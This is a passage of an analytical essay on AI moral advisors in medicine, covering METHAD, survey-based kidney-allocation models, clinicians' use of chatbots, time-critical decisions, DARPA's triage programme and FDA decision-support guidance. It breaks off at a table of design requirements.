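METHAD agreed with the casebooks and ethicists on about three-quarters of new cases, or about 17 of the 23 in each test set. Random guessing between two answers would agree about half the time. The result is respectable for so few cases, but the categories are too small to compare reliably, especially mental health, which has only three cases.

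At first, METHAD's output was 0.3 to 0.6 too favourable to treating fully competent patients who refused a highly beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses do when they refuse blood. Most training cases with large benefits and few side effects had ended in treatment, and the program had not learned that autonomy can override those considerations. Meier and colleagues corrected this by adding cases in which autonomy decides the matter, which they could do because most ethicists agree about competent refusal. If METHAD gave a strange answer about a disputed case, nobody could correct it in the same way without taking a side.

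Meier and colleagues left out justice. Theories of fair distribution differ, and so do health systems. The British system aims to get the most benefit from its budget, while healthcare in the United States traditionally leaves more to individuals. When a treatment might be too expensive, the user has to settle that question without the program. Meier told Relias Media, in *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, that the team did not aim to produce a clinical product that would replace human decisions.

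### What critics found missing in METHAD

Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) point out in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* that a program that learns from committees' verdicts can at best copy the committees. They contrast it with lung cancer detection software, which can outperform radiologists because its training includes early scans where radiologists saw nothing but that later proved to show cancer. Clinical ethics has no later test that proves a committee wrong. The best METHAD could do is combine many committees' judgements, which might still help a hospital that can't convene one.

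Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also think the training cases were rather easy. Long-term survival plainly outweighs short-term pain when surgeons must decide whether to operate on an unconscious adult with a good chance of recovery. It is much less clear whether a child should go through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life, which is how they describe the dilemma over Charlie Gard, a British baby. The trade-offs that hold in easy cases may not hold in harder ones. For such cases they suggest using METHAD to show which weightings lead to stopping treatment and which to continuing it. This would leave the choice of weights to people.

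They do expect METHAD to make decisions more transparent. A committee that sees how much weight the program gave to autonomy can dispute that weight, and must explain why it would give more to beneficence. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, reply that a weight is not a reason. Saying that autonomy outweighed beneficence in this case doesn't explain why it did, just as saying that a football team scored more points doesn't explain why it won.

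Their example comes from one author's work as a clinical ethicist. A 17-year-old who had lived with HIV since birth began to refuse his antiretroviral drugs. The danger to his health alarmed the nurses, but so did the thought of forcing him. The ethicist agreed that staff may sometimes force a life-saving treatment on a distressed patient, particularly when one dose is enough. But this patient would need force twice a day, indefinitely, and the long-term benefit depended on his cooperation. This explanation showed the nurses what set his case apart and gave them reasons they could repeat to his family, which two numbers for autonomy and beneficence would not have done.

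Byrnes and Robinson think a hospital that asked a chatbot to explain METHAD's recommendation would only get a rationalisation. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then looks up respectable medical reasons for one. These reasons might be sound in general, but they did not lead to his recommendation.

The comparison is fair if the question is why the program produced its output, but someone deciding what to do has a different question. If a chatbot had pointed out that forcing this patient would mean forcing him twice a day for years, the nurses could have judged that point on its merits. But they would then be relying on the argument, and METHAD's recommendation would add little to it.

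Byrnes and Robinson's other objection is a dilemma about authority. If clinicians may ignore the program, they will follow it only when they already agree, so it is pointless. If they must obey it, nobody can stop its mistakes. Requiring obedience is clearly dangerous, but the prediction about optional advice looks wrong, since participants in Wolff's and Landes's experiments often moved towards advice they were free to reject. Clinicians might do the same. The program would then influence them without being useful, because they could change their minds without learning why they should.

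A human ethicist avoids much of this because clinicians can supply details that a form with 20 fields has no place for, and the ethicist can answer their doubts. A language model could also have this kind of conversation, which METHAD cannot, so the form's rigidity is a weakness of one design rather than of every advisor for clinicians.

### From survey to model: who gets a kidney

METHAD takes its principles from a textbook. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, would find out what people think matters and build a model from that. Their test case is narrower still. About 100,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney when they wrote, and hospitals often have to decide which of two patients should receive one. The method has these steps:

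1. *Gather features.* Researchers ask the public, doctors and administrators which facts about patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. *Edit the list.* They remove duplicates, clarify vague answers and add features that ethicists consider relevant but respondents forgot.
3. *Test the list.* New respondents say whether they agree with it. This gives three lists: relevant features, irrelevant ones and controversial ones.
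4. *Set up conflicts.* Respondents choose between pairs of patients for whom the features point in different directions, for example a younger patient who drinks heavily and an older one with two children. They can also flip a coin, which shows that they see no significant difference.
5. *Fit a model.* Machine learning finds which features affect each person's choices and how these features interact, then checks its predictions on new choices.
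6. *Correct the model.* Researchers estimate how people would choose if they were informed, unbiased and not confused. They might give some respondents more information than others, for instance, and measure how much the choices change.

In early surveys, the vast majority of respondents agreed that race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth should not count. Almost all agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and likelihood of success should count. Most also thought that smoking and drug or alcohol abuse should matter. They were more divided about mental health, criminal records and the number of people who depend on the patient. Public opinion on these points differs from current practice, which relies mostly on medical facts and time on the list.

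The number of possible comparisons in the fourth step grows quickly as features are added. If each feature favours one patient or the other, three features allow three different conflicts, ten allow 511, and twenty allow more than half a million. The researchers therefore have to keep the most informative comparisons and leave out most of the rest. They also expect features to interact. Many respondents may count having five children in a patient's favour, but not if that patient has a conviction for child abuse.

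A model that never receives a patient's race could still treat patients differently by race if it used a seemingly harmless feature such as postcode. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would check for this by comparing outcomes for patients who differ only in race, so someone has to record patients' race even though the model does not use it.

The finished model would serve as a check on a doctor's own judgement. A surgeon who thinks that patient A should get the kidney could use a model trained on her earlier choices to predict what she would say without ignorance, confusion or bias. Agreement would justify more confidence, and disagreement would be a reason to think again or consult the ethics committee. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that the model would provide evidence about what is really right.

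### Preferences and reasons

In the book *Moral AI*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and Vincent Conitzer present a five-step version of this approach: survey people's moral views, find out how they weigh considerations, correct for ignorance and bias, combine individual views into group judgements, and build the model. In *Computer programs for moral advice*, Lindblom and Gustavsson (2026) call the approach promising but argue that it collects the wrong kind of data. They think developers should gather reasons instead of preferences, make room for deliberation instead of relying on rankings, and avoid confusing a prediction with a judgement.

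An invented example shows why reasons matter. Two respondents would both give a kidney to a 30-year-old woman rather than a 60-year-old man. One chooses her because she will probably live longer with it. The other thinks everyone deserves a fair share of life and she has had less of hers. Their choices are identical, so a model of their preferences treats them alike. But if the woman had a heart condition and would live no longer with the kidney than the man would, the first respondent would no longer have that reason to choose her, while the second might think she deserves it even more.

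The method partly answers this objection. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg plan experiments that vary life expectancy separately from age, which would tell these two respondents apart. In their first step, they also ask what *should* count, and "because she will live longer" is a natural answer, so the data records more than likes and dislikes. But the experimenters have to guess in advance which reasons might lie behind a choice, while a person explaining a choice can give a reason nobody had thought of.

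The distinction between rankings and deliberation is harder to accommodate. The correction step gives respondents more facts, but it does not let them hear each other's arguments. Someone who wants to count alcohol abuse against patients might change his mind after a nurse explains how addiction works, and the nurse might change hers after hearing from the family of a patient who died waiting. Surveying people separately leaves out these changes of mind. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg could reply that real committees often deliberate badly because they are short of time and listen to some members more than others.

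Confusing prediction with judgement is mainly a danger for users. A tired surgeon could easily read "You would choose patient A if you were better informed", which is a prediction about the surgeon, as the verdict that "patient A ought to have the kidney". The model is therefore not purely an information tool, even though its output is literally a factual prediction.

### Problems that remain inside a domain

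Even in a narrow domain, an advisor may learn from bad past decisions. Liu and colleagues warn that an advisor for police officers trained on past policing would be unlikely to give ethical advice about encounters with Black citizens. They raise the same issue about clinical ethics, where past consultations are useful training data only to the extent that they lived up to the profession's values. Meier and colleagues used casebooks instead of their own hospital's records to reduce local influences, and the kidney method uses surveys instead of past allocations. These choices avoid some errors but risk others, since casebooks may favor tidy teaching cases and surveys may reflect the public's prejudices. Before choosing a domain, developers would have to ask whether its past decisions are worth imitating, as well as whether there are enough of them.

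IBM Watson shows that a narrow field does not guarantee success. Giubilini and Savulescu had cited this system, meant to provide diagnoses and treatment recommendations, as an example of what artificial advisors could do. Liu and colleagues report that IBM shelved the project in 2020. Watson had learned from limited data and had made unsafe and incorrect recommendations for cancer treatment. It also judged treatments only by how long a patient would survive free of disease, so it could not take account of what patients themselves valued, such as a preference for six good months at home over a year of exhausting treatment.

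Watson's failure is evidence against the idea that a narrow subject makes reliable advice easy. It is not equally strong evidence against every kind of narrowness, because part of the problem was that Watson used too few considerations, not that its subject was too broad. METHAD at least takes into account how the patient weighs length of life against its quality.

Value conflicts also remain when an advisor is restricted to one domain. The restriction makes them more familiar and gives people records of how others dealt with them, but it cannot settle them. Principlism gives clinicians a common list of principles but does not rank them, and the omission of justice from METHAD shows that a dispute between moral theories can reappear inside a single principle. Some ethicists reject principlism and prefer to reason from similar cases, patients' stories or feminist ethics. Meier and colleagues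 accept that people should use METHAD only where they find principlism appropriate.

Finally, users' problems don't stay within one field. The man deciding about his mother's care might ask a clinical advisor whether someone with her degree of dementia can validly refuse to move, which is a standard question in clinical ethics. In the same conversation, he might ask whether he would be a bad son if he visited only at weekends. If the advisor answers, it does so outside the field in which it was tested, and he may not notice. People still followed AdviceAI on a new problem after it had given them useless advice on the previous one. If the advisor declines, he can ask a general chatbot instead. A domain limit can therefore control what one product does, but it has much less control over where people take their questions. The limit also depends on the system being designed to recognise when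 a question falls outside its field.

### General chatbots and clinical staff

Hospital staff already have AI tools that aren't limited to one domain. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) reported bioethicists' worries that clinicians might ask a chatbot instead of requesting an ethics consultation. Craig Klugman, a bioethicist at DePaul University, thought this tempting partly because clinicians often dislike the ethicist's answer. An algorithm is easier to ignore than an ethicist who has put a note in the patient's chart.

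Klugman tested Google's Gemini on some invented cases and others loosely based on real ones. It handled easy questions, such as who should decide for an unconscious patient with no family. Its answers to complex cases were less certain and offered only general steps, such as a family meeting. In every case it recommended an ethics consultation. This was one person's informal test of a model that is now old, so it gives little idea of how well current models would perform. Klugman himself expected that AI might be able to do things a month later that it could not do then.

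Benjamin Krohmal, who directs an ethics centre at a hospital in Washington, instead divided clinical ethics by type of question. He thought chatbots could help with general questions, and could help clinicians identify ethical issues and think of questions to ask, but that questions about a particular patient should generally go to an ethicist or a committee. One reason is privacy, since typing in a patient's details can amount to sharing them with a third party. Another is that ethicists often resolve a disagreement by talking to the patient, the family and the staff, and sometimes discover a fact that changes the question. This division fits well with limiting AI advisors to providing information. A better model would not remove the need to speak to the family or make it acceptable to send the patient's records to an outside company.

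### Is the feasibility argument obsolete?

Liu and colleagues proposed a medical advisor in 2022 partly because they thought a single advisor for all moral decisions would need an astronomical amount of computing power to cover every priority and every aspect of every decision. Even one domain seems to have been hard to cover, since METHAD needed a form with 20 fields and still left out one of principlism's four principles.

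General language models have largely made this argument outdated. They accept descriptions in ordinary words and can discuss medicine, money and friendship without a separate program for each. Christian Terwiesch, who helped compare a chatbot's advice with that of a newspaper's ethics columnist, told Scientific American that ethics checkers may become as common as spellcheckers. Models can now easily produce advice on any subject, but the advice isn't necessarily good. They scored unevenly in *MoReBench* at identifying relevant considerations, so a fluent answer can still leave some out.

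The availability of data is also a weaker reason to prefer medicine than it was, because general models already have broad training. The stronger remaining reason to limit an advisor to one domain is that it can be tested there. A hospital can give an advisor 200 of its past consultations, compare the answers with those of its ethicists and see which kinds of case they disagree on, as Meier and colleagues did on a small scale. The comparison would measure agreement rather than correctness, but the ethicists could then review the cases where they and the advisor differed. No equivalent sample exists for moral life as a whole, which includes tax, divorce and old grudges. Lange's rule that people should not defer to a system outside the field where it has been validated can be applied only if that field is defined.

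Another reason is that medicine has people whose job is to review difficult decisions, and they could notice an advisor's repeated mistakes. But Byrnes and Robinson point out that a main motive for using the software is to save the cost of ethicists. A hospital that dismissed its ethicists would lose the supervision that made it suitable for an AI advisor.

Clinicians also need to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and a shared framework gives them terms for doing so. Someone deciding whether to lend money to his brother has no professional code to appeal to and no obvious expert to check the advice.

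None of these reasons requires a model trained only on medicine. A broad model may be better, because it could flag that a discharge plan depends on a daughter who cannot leave her job. But the hospital must offer the advisor only for a narrow range of decisions on which it has checked the advisor's answers. Good results on those decisions would be very weak evidence about whether the same model should advise the daughter on giving up her job.

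## Emergencies and decisions under time pressure

A hospital that has checked an AI advisor against its own past consultations still has to decide when staff may use it. An ethics committee can often meet tomorrow, but staff have only minutes to act when a patient's heart has stopped. Liu's 2023 talk excludes such emergencies from an advisor's role, whereas Liu and colleagues had earlier cited them as a reason to use one. The choice between these positions depends partly on what counts as an emergency and on what people do with advice they have no time to consider.

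### What makes a decision an emergency

People use the word "emergency" loosely, and it often stands in for one of its neighbours:

- A *deadline* is a time after which an option disappears.
- A decision has *high stakes* if a wrong choice would do serious harm.
- A choice is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it later.
- An *emergency* is a situation in which serious harm is close or already happening, and grows while people wait.

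A traveller with one minute to choose between two trains has a deadline but no emergency. The medical decisions below all have high stakes but differ in other ways.

| Decision | Time available | Cost of waiting | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to resuscitate a patient whose heart has stopped | Minutes | Brain damage, then death | Staff can stop an attempt, but cannot start one an hour later |
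| Whether to withdraw life support | Days | Often small, though the patient may suffer for longer | Staff can withdraw support later, but cannot reverse a death |
| Whether to order a quarantine | Weeks | The disease may spread | Officials can lift the order, but cannot give back the lost weeks |

The quarantine order is an emergency in the ordinary sense, but officials have time to question an advisor's figures and ask for others. Withdrawing life support is at least as serious as most emergencies, and the family and staff can still meet, argue and wait overnight before deciding. A limit that excluded all emergencies would therefore rule out advice on the quarantine, which officials have time to weigh, while allowing advice to the hurried traveller, who has no time to weigh it.

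A better test compares the time available with the time the user needs. A decision is *time-critical* if

*t*<sub>available</sub> < *t*<sub>read</sub> + *t*<sub>check</sub> + *t*<sub>weigh</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub>

On this definition, the answer depends on the advice as well as the situation. A doctor with three minutes can take in one line about a patient's recorded wishes but not two pages of arguments.

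Irreversibility also matters because people can sometimes gain time by choosing an option they can reverse. A doctor who is unsure whether to resuscitate can start now and stop later. She has only minutes to decide whether to start, but may have days to decide whether to withdraw treatment. The drawback is that a patient who had refused resuscitation then gets treatment she did not want, and perhaps broken ribs.

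### The argument for the time limit

Liu's slide gives no reason for excluding emergencies. A case for doing so can be reconstructed from the reasons for leaving the verdict to the user:

1. Information leaves a decision with users only if they can weigh it.
2. Severe time pressure prevents them from weighing it.
3. They can then only do what the information seems to favour, or ignore it.
4. Information that influences people in an emergency therefore works as a verdict.
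5. An advisor should leave the verdict to its users.

It follows that people should not use an advisor in emergencies.

Suppose the mother in the care-home example collapses and a doctor asks an AI advisor for information. It answers that few people of the mother's age with advanced dementia survive resuscitation and leave hospital. If the doctor has only a minute to decide, she will probably take this as advice not to resuscitate, although with a day to think she might ask how many "few" is and whether the figure covers patients whose collapse a nurse saw at once.

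The fifth premise is the information limit, that advisors should only inform people. Without it, the argument shows only that advice in an emergency works as a verdict, which is no problem for anyone who thinks advisors may give verdicts. So on this argument the time limit depends on the information limit, but not vice versa. If the second premise were false, someone could accept the information limit and still let advisors inform people in an emergency.

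The second premise is too strong as stated. Emergency doctors weigh some considerations quickly because they have met them hundreds of times, and some facts need little weighing. The argument works best for unfamiliar choices and for information that supports conflicting options.

Another argument for limiting AI advisors to decisions without time pressure applies whether they give facts or verdicts. Hurried users are less likely to notice wrong advice, so more of the advisor's mistakes reach the patient. But the argument depends on the advisor's error rate, so it would not apply to a sufficiently accurate advisor.

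### The case for advice in emergencies

Giubilini and Savulescu think that people fall short of their own moral standards most when they have little time or face an emergency. They cannot gather the facts, and they rely on intuition instead of calculation. Fear also makes an outcome seem more probable than it is. Software could collect and process the relevant facts in seconds, and fear would not distort its estimates. If an advisor is most useful where unaided decisions are worst, excluding it from emergencies rules out its most valuable use.

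Giubilini and Savulescu use quarantine as an example. Outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but governments did not impose quarantines for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness and death. They attribute the difference to sudden disasters gripping people more than familiar ones do. They imagine an AI advisor that would gather data on a disease, estimate its spread and name the most effective policy that still meets minimal ethical requirements, such as respect for privacy.

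The example has two weaknesses. Mosquitoes spread malaria, so confining patients would do much less against it than against an infection that passes directly between people, and treating the two diseases differently may be consistent. More importantly, a health ministry usually has time to check an advisor's estimates. The example supports using advisors in some emergencies, but it does not show that people should use advice they cannot weigh.

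Liu and colleagues come closer to the hard case by applying the same claim to clinicians, most of whom they think work under time pressure. They expect the benefit to be greatest where hospitals have few ethicists. They also warn that clinicians would judge the advice with the same biases as anyone else and might lose skill by relying on it. Both warnings seem more serious in an emergency, when a biased first reaction may decide whether the doctor follows the advice, but neither changes the view of emergencies in the 2022 paper.

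The best reason for allowing advice in emergencies is that users have less opportunity for the reasoning that the information limit protects. A doctor with one minute will not reach a considered judgement with or without the advisor, so withholding a verdict leaves her with a hurried judgement. If that judgement is worse, any harm falls on the patient. Enoch's defence of moral deference is based on concern for the people who bear the risk, so it is stronger here than it was for the man who had weeks to think about a care home.

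Defenders of restricting AI advisors to decisions without time pressure can answer that a doctor who learns to follow the software in a crisis may follow it on calmer days too, and will be less prepared when it fails. They also have to show that this loss outweighs the benefit of any better decisions she makes with the software in the meantime.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows what that depends on. Suppose that each decision has two options, and that a decision counts as right if the person would endorse it later with all the facts and plenty of time. Let the advisor's verdict be right with probability *a*. Users wrongly reject a share *w* of its good verdicts and catch a share *c* of its bad ones. The share of right decisions is then

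*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If an advisor is right 75 percent of the time, users who have time to think might reject 10 percent of its good verdicts and catch 60 percent of its bad ones, so 82.5 percent of their decisions would be correct. Users in a hurry might reject 2 percent of the good verdicts and catch only 10 percent of the bad ones, so 76 percent would be correct. The other figures in the table are assumed.

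| Kind of help | Right decisions with time | Right decisions without time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% |
| Information only | 88% | 62% |
| A verdict | 82.5% | 76% |

With these numbers, limiting the advisor to information is good policy when people have time, since they decide correctly 5.5 percentage points more often with information than with a verdict. When they don't have time, a verdict beats information by 14 points and no help by 16, so keeping the advisor out of emergencies would mean 16 more wrong decisions in every hundred.

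Emergencies may be hard for the advisor too, because nobody has typed in the important facts. If its accuracy falls to 50 percent, hurried users who follow it will be right in 54 percent of cases, six points worse than without help. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 57 percent. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the advisor does better in an emergency than a hurried person would. Evidence that people decide badly in a hurry cannot settle this on its own.

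Better checking would also help hurried users. If they caught 30 percent of the first advisor's mistakes instead of 10 percent, their share of right decisions would rise from 76 to 81 percent.

Nobody knows the real figures for moral advice. METHAD's test results are a poor guide to emergencies because nobody could fill in its form during a cardiac arrest. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally. Wrongly failing to resuscitate someone is usually worse than wrongly starting and then stopping an hour later, so an advisor that makes fewer mistakes overall could still do more harm.

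### What time pressure does to judgement and reliance

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) gives a theoretical account of why hurry might damage moral judgement. It divides moral reasoning into *breadth*, how much of the situation a person takes into account, and *depth*, how far the person thinks through the consequences. Both use up the same limited time and attention.

In their model, breadth is the number of parties a person considers plus the number of links between them. A doctor who considers the patient, her son and the nurse, with a link between each pair, has a breadth of 3 + 3 = 6. If an advisor reminds her of the patient's daughter, who is linked to all of them, breadth rises to 4 + 6 = 10. If the doctor still has only a minute to decide, she has less time to think through the consequences for each person. The model therefore implies that a list of everyone affected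 could make a hurried decision worse, even though it would help on an ordinary day. This is also why the table above shows so little benefit from information for hurried people.

In a brief summary of other researchers' experiments, Kanwal and colleagues report that time pressure and mental load impair deeper moral reasoning but leave surface judgements intact. Adults under mental load also pay more attention to outcomes and less to intentions, as young children do. The summary gives little idea of how large these effects are. It supports a weaker version of the second premise, in which hurry makes people worse at combining considerations but does not stop them from judging. A shift towards outcomes is not always a mistake, since a medic sorting casualties probably should think mostly about who will survive.

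The other half of the question is whether hurried people rely more on machines. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes between errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. Limiting the advisor to information does not protect against either error. In the collapse example, the doctor would make an error of commission if she withheld resuscitation because of a misleading statistic, and an error of omission if she never asked about the patient's wishes because the advisor had not mentioned them.

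The FDA holds that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users have no time to consider other information. Its only cited source for this is a paper that M. L. Cummings presented at an aeronautics conference in 2004. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects that Cummings's paper predates widespread smartphone use and that doctors make critical decisions quickly throughout their careers. The paper's age does not make its conclusion false, and the mechanism is plausible, but one conference paper from another field is weak evidence about how doctors use software and even weaker evidence about moral advice.

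People often follow AI moral advice even when they have time to think, so time pressure may increase their reliance on it less than the FDA's reasoning suggests. But it could also remove the last safeguard, people's scrutiny of the reasons given. Participants in the AdviceAI experiment turned against advice that came with absurd reasons, and someone with ten seconds might not notice the absurdity. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a time limit for half of the participants.

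### Battlefield triage and DARPA's In the Moment programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has responded to time pressure in the opposite way. Its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), asked for algorithms that could take over decisions in fields such as combat triage with the human "off the loop", meaning that nobody has to approve each decision. These systems would make decisions rather than advise on them, but a moral advisor also comes close to deciding when nobody has time to weigh its advice.

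Turek, in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, explains that the programme treats trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions. Its central idea is that people will delegate more readily to a machine that shares their priorities. Researchers therefore measure a medic's attributes, such as these:

- *merit focus*: how far the medic takes into account whether patients are to blame for what happened;
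- *affiliation focus*: how far the medic favours patients from the medic's own unit;
- *personal safety*: how much weight the medic gives to their own safety;
- *search or stay*: whether the medic prefers to look for more casualties or to keep treating those already found.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios. Each scenario offers several options that express a high or low level of an attribute, and often none of them is the right answer. The software company Kitware describes its system in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a separate calculation picks the option closest to the medic's scores.

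For example, suppose that a medic scores 0.2 on merit focus and 0.8 on affiliation focus. Treating a driver from his own unit who caused a crash might rate 0.1 and 0.9, and treating a stranger whom the driver hit might rate 0.9 and 0.2. If the system adds up the differences, the first option is 0.2 away from the medic's scores and the second is 1.3 away, so it chooses treating the driver. The medic would probably have done the same, but the procedure doesn't test whether he ought to.

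In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues showed decisions by AI systems to 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. The systems matched each participant's attributes to different degrees. Participants trusted a system more when it matched them more closely, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.23, so alignment accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between an aligned system and a baseline system, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time. These results are compatible because people can reliably prefer one system even if their trust ratings depend mostly on other things.

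British researchers ran a similar trial in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement from Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, participants first made decisions in desktop scenarios and in virtual reality. They then reviewed the responses of a supposed lead medic and decided whether to delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. The announcement includes no figures.

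The programme has since moved partly away from medicine. DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work* (2023) described a first phase on triage in small military units and a second on mass casualties. Kitware reports that the second phase began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity, and raises the target for how often people prefer the aligned system from 60 to 85 percent. McVay and colleagues still list emergency back-up for medics among possible future uses.

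These studies measure whether people would hand over a decision, not whether patients would do better. A medic who favours his own unit may trust a machine that does the same, though many people would call this a bias. Giubilini and Savulescu wanted an advisor to correct such failings when time is short. A system that copies a medic's priorities removes the effects of hurry but doesn't correct the priorities themselves.

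Still, the participants had time to look at the machine's decisions before they chose whether to delegate. If medics did this before a mission, they would weigh some of the considerations in advance. This answers part of the argument for limiting AI advisors to decisions without time pressure, although reviewing sample cases cannot show how the machine will treat a case that differs from all of them.

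### The FDA's rule for time-critical software

The FDA's approach to clinical software is the closest thing to an official time limit. It concerns diagnosis and treatment, so it applies to moral advice only by analogy.

Since 2016, US law has exempted decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The first two concern the data it uses, and the third requires it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The fourth requires it to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Limiting AI moral advisors to providing information has a similar purpose, which is to protect the user's own judgement.

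The FDA's interpretation of these criteria is not legally binding, and it changed in January 2026. Fulmer and Paulsen presented the earlier version for the agency in *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), and Faruq and Deoras presented the new one in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

| Question | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Is time-critical software exempt? | No, under both the third and the fourth criterion | No, under the fourth criterion |
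| Is software that gives one specific recommendation exempt? | No, under the third criterion | No, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |

The FDA thus now lets software name a single treatment without oversight if the doctor has time to review the reasons, but it still oversees software that lists options for a decision with no time for review. It treats the chance to review as more important than the form of the output. This supports the first premise of the argument for the time limit, that help leaves a decision with users only if they can weigh that help.

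Several of the agency's examples describe software with the same function and differ only in urgency. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid enforcement, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Software that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain can also avoid enforcement, but not if it covers acute back pain after an accident.

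These examples also show that the boundary is unclear. A doctor could check a good deal in 24 hours, so the risk prediction might not be time-critical under the earlier definition. The FDA seems to consider both how soon the harm may occur and how long a review would take. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

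Software that fails the fourth criterion can still be used, but the FDA oversees it as a medical device, as it does software that warns staff of a stroke or sepsis. The analogy therefore supports requiring stronger evidence from developers before anyone uses a moral advisor in an emergency, which is a weaker conclusion than the time limit. Someone could reply that moral advisors have no equivalent of a clinical trial, because people disagree about the right answers. Until a convincing test exists, requiring stronger evidence would keep moral advisors out of emergencies anyway.

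The FDA's approach may change again as it considers generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use this technology. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper rates risk on two scales: how independently the device acts, from giving information to acting autonomously, and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Neither scale measures time directly. The paper does not commit the agency to anything, so the January guidance still stands.

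### Rules agreed in advance

People can also weigh the moral considerations before an emergency. Suppose a hospital expects a shortage of ventilators. Over two months, its ethics committee uses an AI advisor to gather survival figures, list the people an allocation rule would affect and invent cases that might expose its flaws. One draft of the rule gives the last ventilator to the patient with the better chance of survival. The advisor describes two patients with chances of 61 and 60 percent, and the committee decides that a lottery would be fairer whenever the difference is below ten percentage points.

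When the shortage comes, a doctor applies the rule without consulting the advisor. This arrangement respects all three limits, because the committee has used AI only for information, in one domain and with plenty of time. The second premise of the argument for the time limit also doesn't apply, because people weighed the considerations when they had time to.

The doctor who applies the rule may not have helped to write it, so she still defers to someone. But she can ask her colleagues for their reasons beforehand and object if she disagrees, and they can answer for the rule afterwards. This is better than having to trust an AI's verdict during the crisis.

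A more difficult problem is that rules only cover the options that the people who wrote them thought of. *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues, 2018) discusses situations in which every known option violates a moral requirement but a better one may exist. For example, a train is about to hit five workers, and the driver can switch it to a track with one worker on it. She has about ten seconds to act, and the cab is full of controls she has not tried. She may miss a way to save everyone if she considers only the two tracks, but if she searches for too long, she loses the chance to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that a machine in her place would need to stop searching at some point and take the least bad action it has found.

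A hospital could write the same idea into its rule. Staff might spend five minutes asking nearby hospitals for a spare ventilator and then apply the order of priority. Software could help with the search even during the emergency, since whether another hospital has a ventilator is a factual question.

Hospitals might also want software to apply the rule. "Under your hospital's rule, patient A comes first" is a conditional verdict, and it counts as information only if the rule settles the case without interpretation. If the software estimates the patients' chances at 70 and 59 percent, the rule favours the first patient, but an error of two points in either estimate could mean the rule requires a lottery instead. The doctor needs to know that such a small error could change the result, and she may not have time to find out.

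Families can prepare too. The man could ask his mother, while she can still answer, whether she would want resuscitation, and tell his sister and the care home what she said.

### Quick factual look-ups

Even with good preparation, the people on the spot may not know what a patient wanted. Software can help in an emergency by finding the patient's *advance directive*, a document stating beforehand which treatments they would accept or refuse. A doctor can read "She refused resuscitation in March 2025" in seconds, see the document and act on a principle the doctor already accepts, that a valid refusal counts. There is time to use that information, though there would not be time to consider a page of arguments, so the same test that excludes other advice allows this exception.

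The FDA also distinguishes look-ups from advice. Software that only displays or prints records does not count as decision support if it meets conditions set by law.

The most dangerous result is "no directive found", because a hurried doctor may take it to mean that the patient has no directive. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients have refused resuscitation in writing and the software finds 90 percent of these documents. It finds 27 and reports nothing for the other 73 patients, 3 of whom (about 4 percent) did refuse. If it finds only 60 percent of the documents, it reports nothing for 82 patients, 12 of whom (about 15 percent) refused. Doctors need to know which records the software searched, and hospitals should know roughly how many directives it misses.

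A directive can also be unclear. "No heroic measures" might or might not cover a few minutes of chest compressions, and a directive that the mother signed ten years ago may not reflect what she wants now. A summary would hide these doubts, so the software should show the original wording and the date. If the wording is unclear, the doctor has to make a moral decision that she can't settle by looking something up in the time she has. It is then often safer to start treatment and review it within hours, because treatment can still be stopped later.

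Even a brief statement of fact can sway a hurried reader. If the software adds that the patient is 88 and has dementia, the doctor may take this as a hint that resuscitation is not worthwhile. A hospital can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand that the software will report the same kinds of facts for every patient.

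## Design requirements that follow from the three limits

When a hospital decides in advance which facts its software will report, it turns a limit into a requirement that programmers can implement and inspectors can check. Designers can do the same for advisors used outside hospitals. Most of the requirements below are reconstructed from the arguments for each limit. Each comes with a test of compliance and a way software could pass that test and still fail its user.

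### Requirements for the information limit

| Requirement | Test of compliance | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
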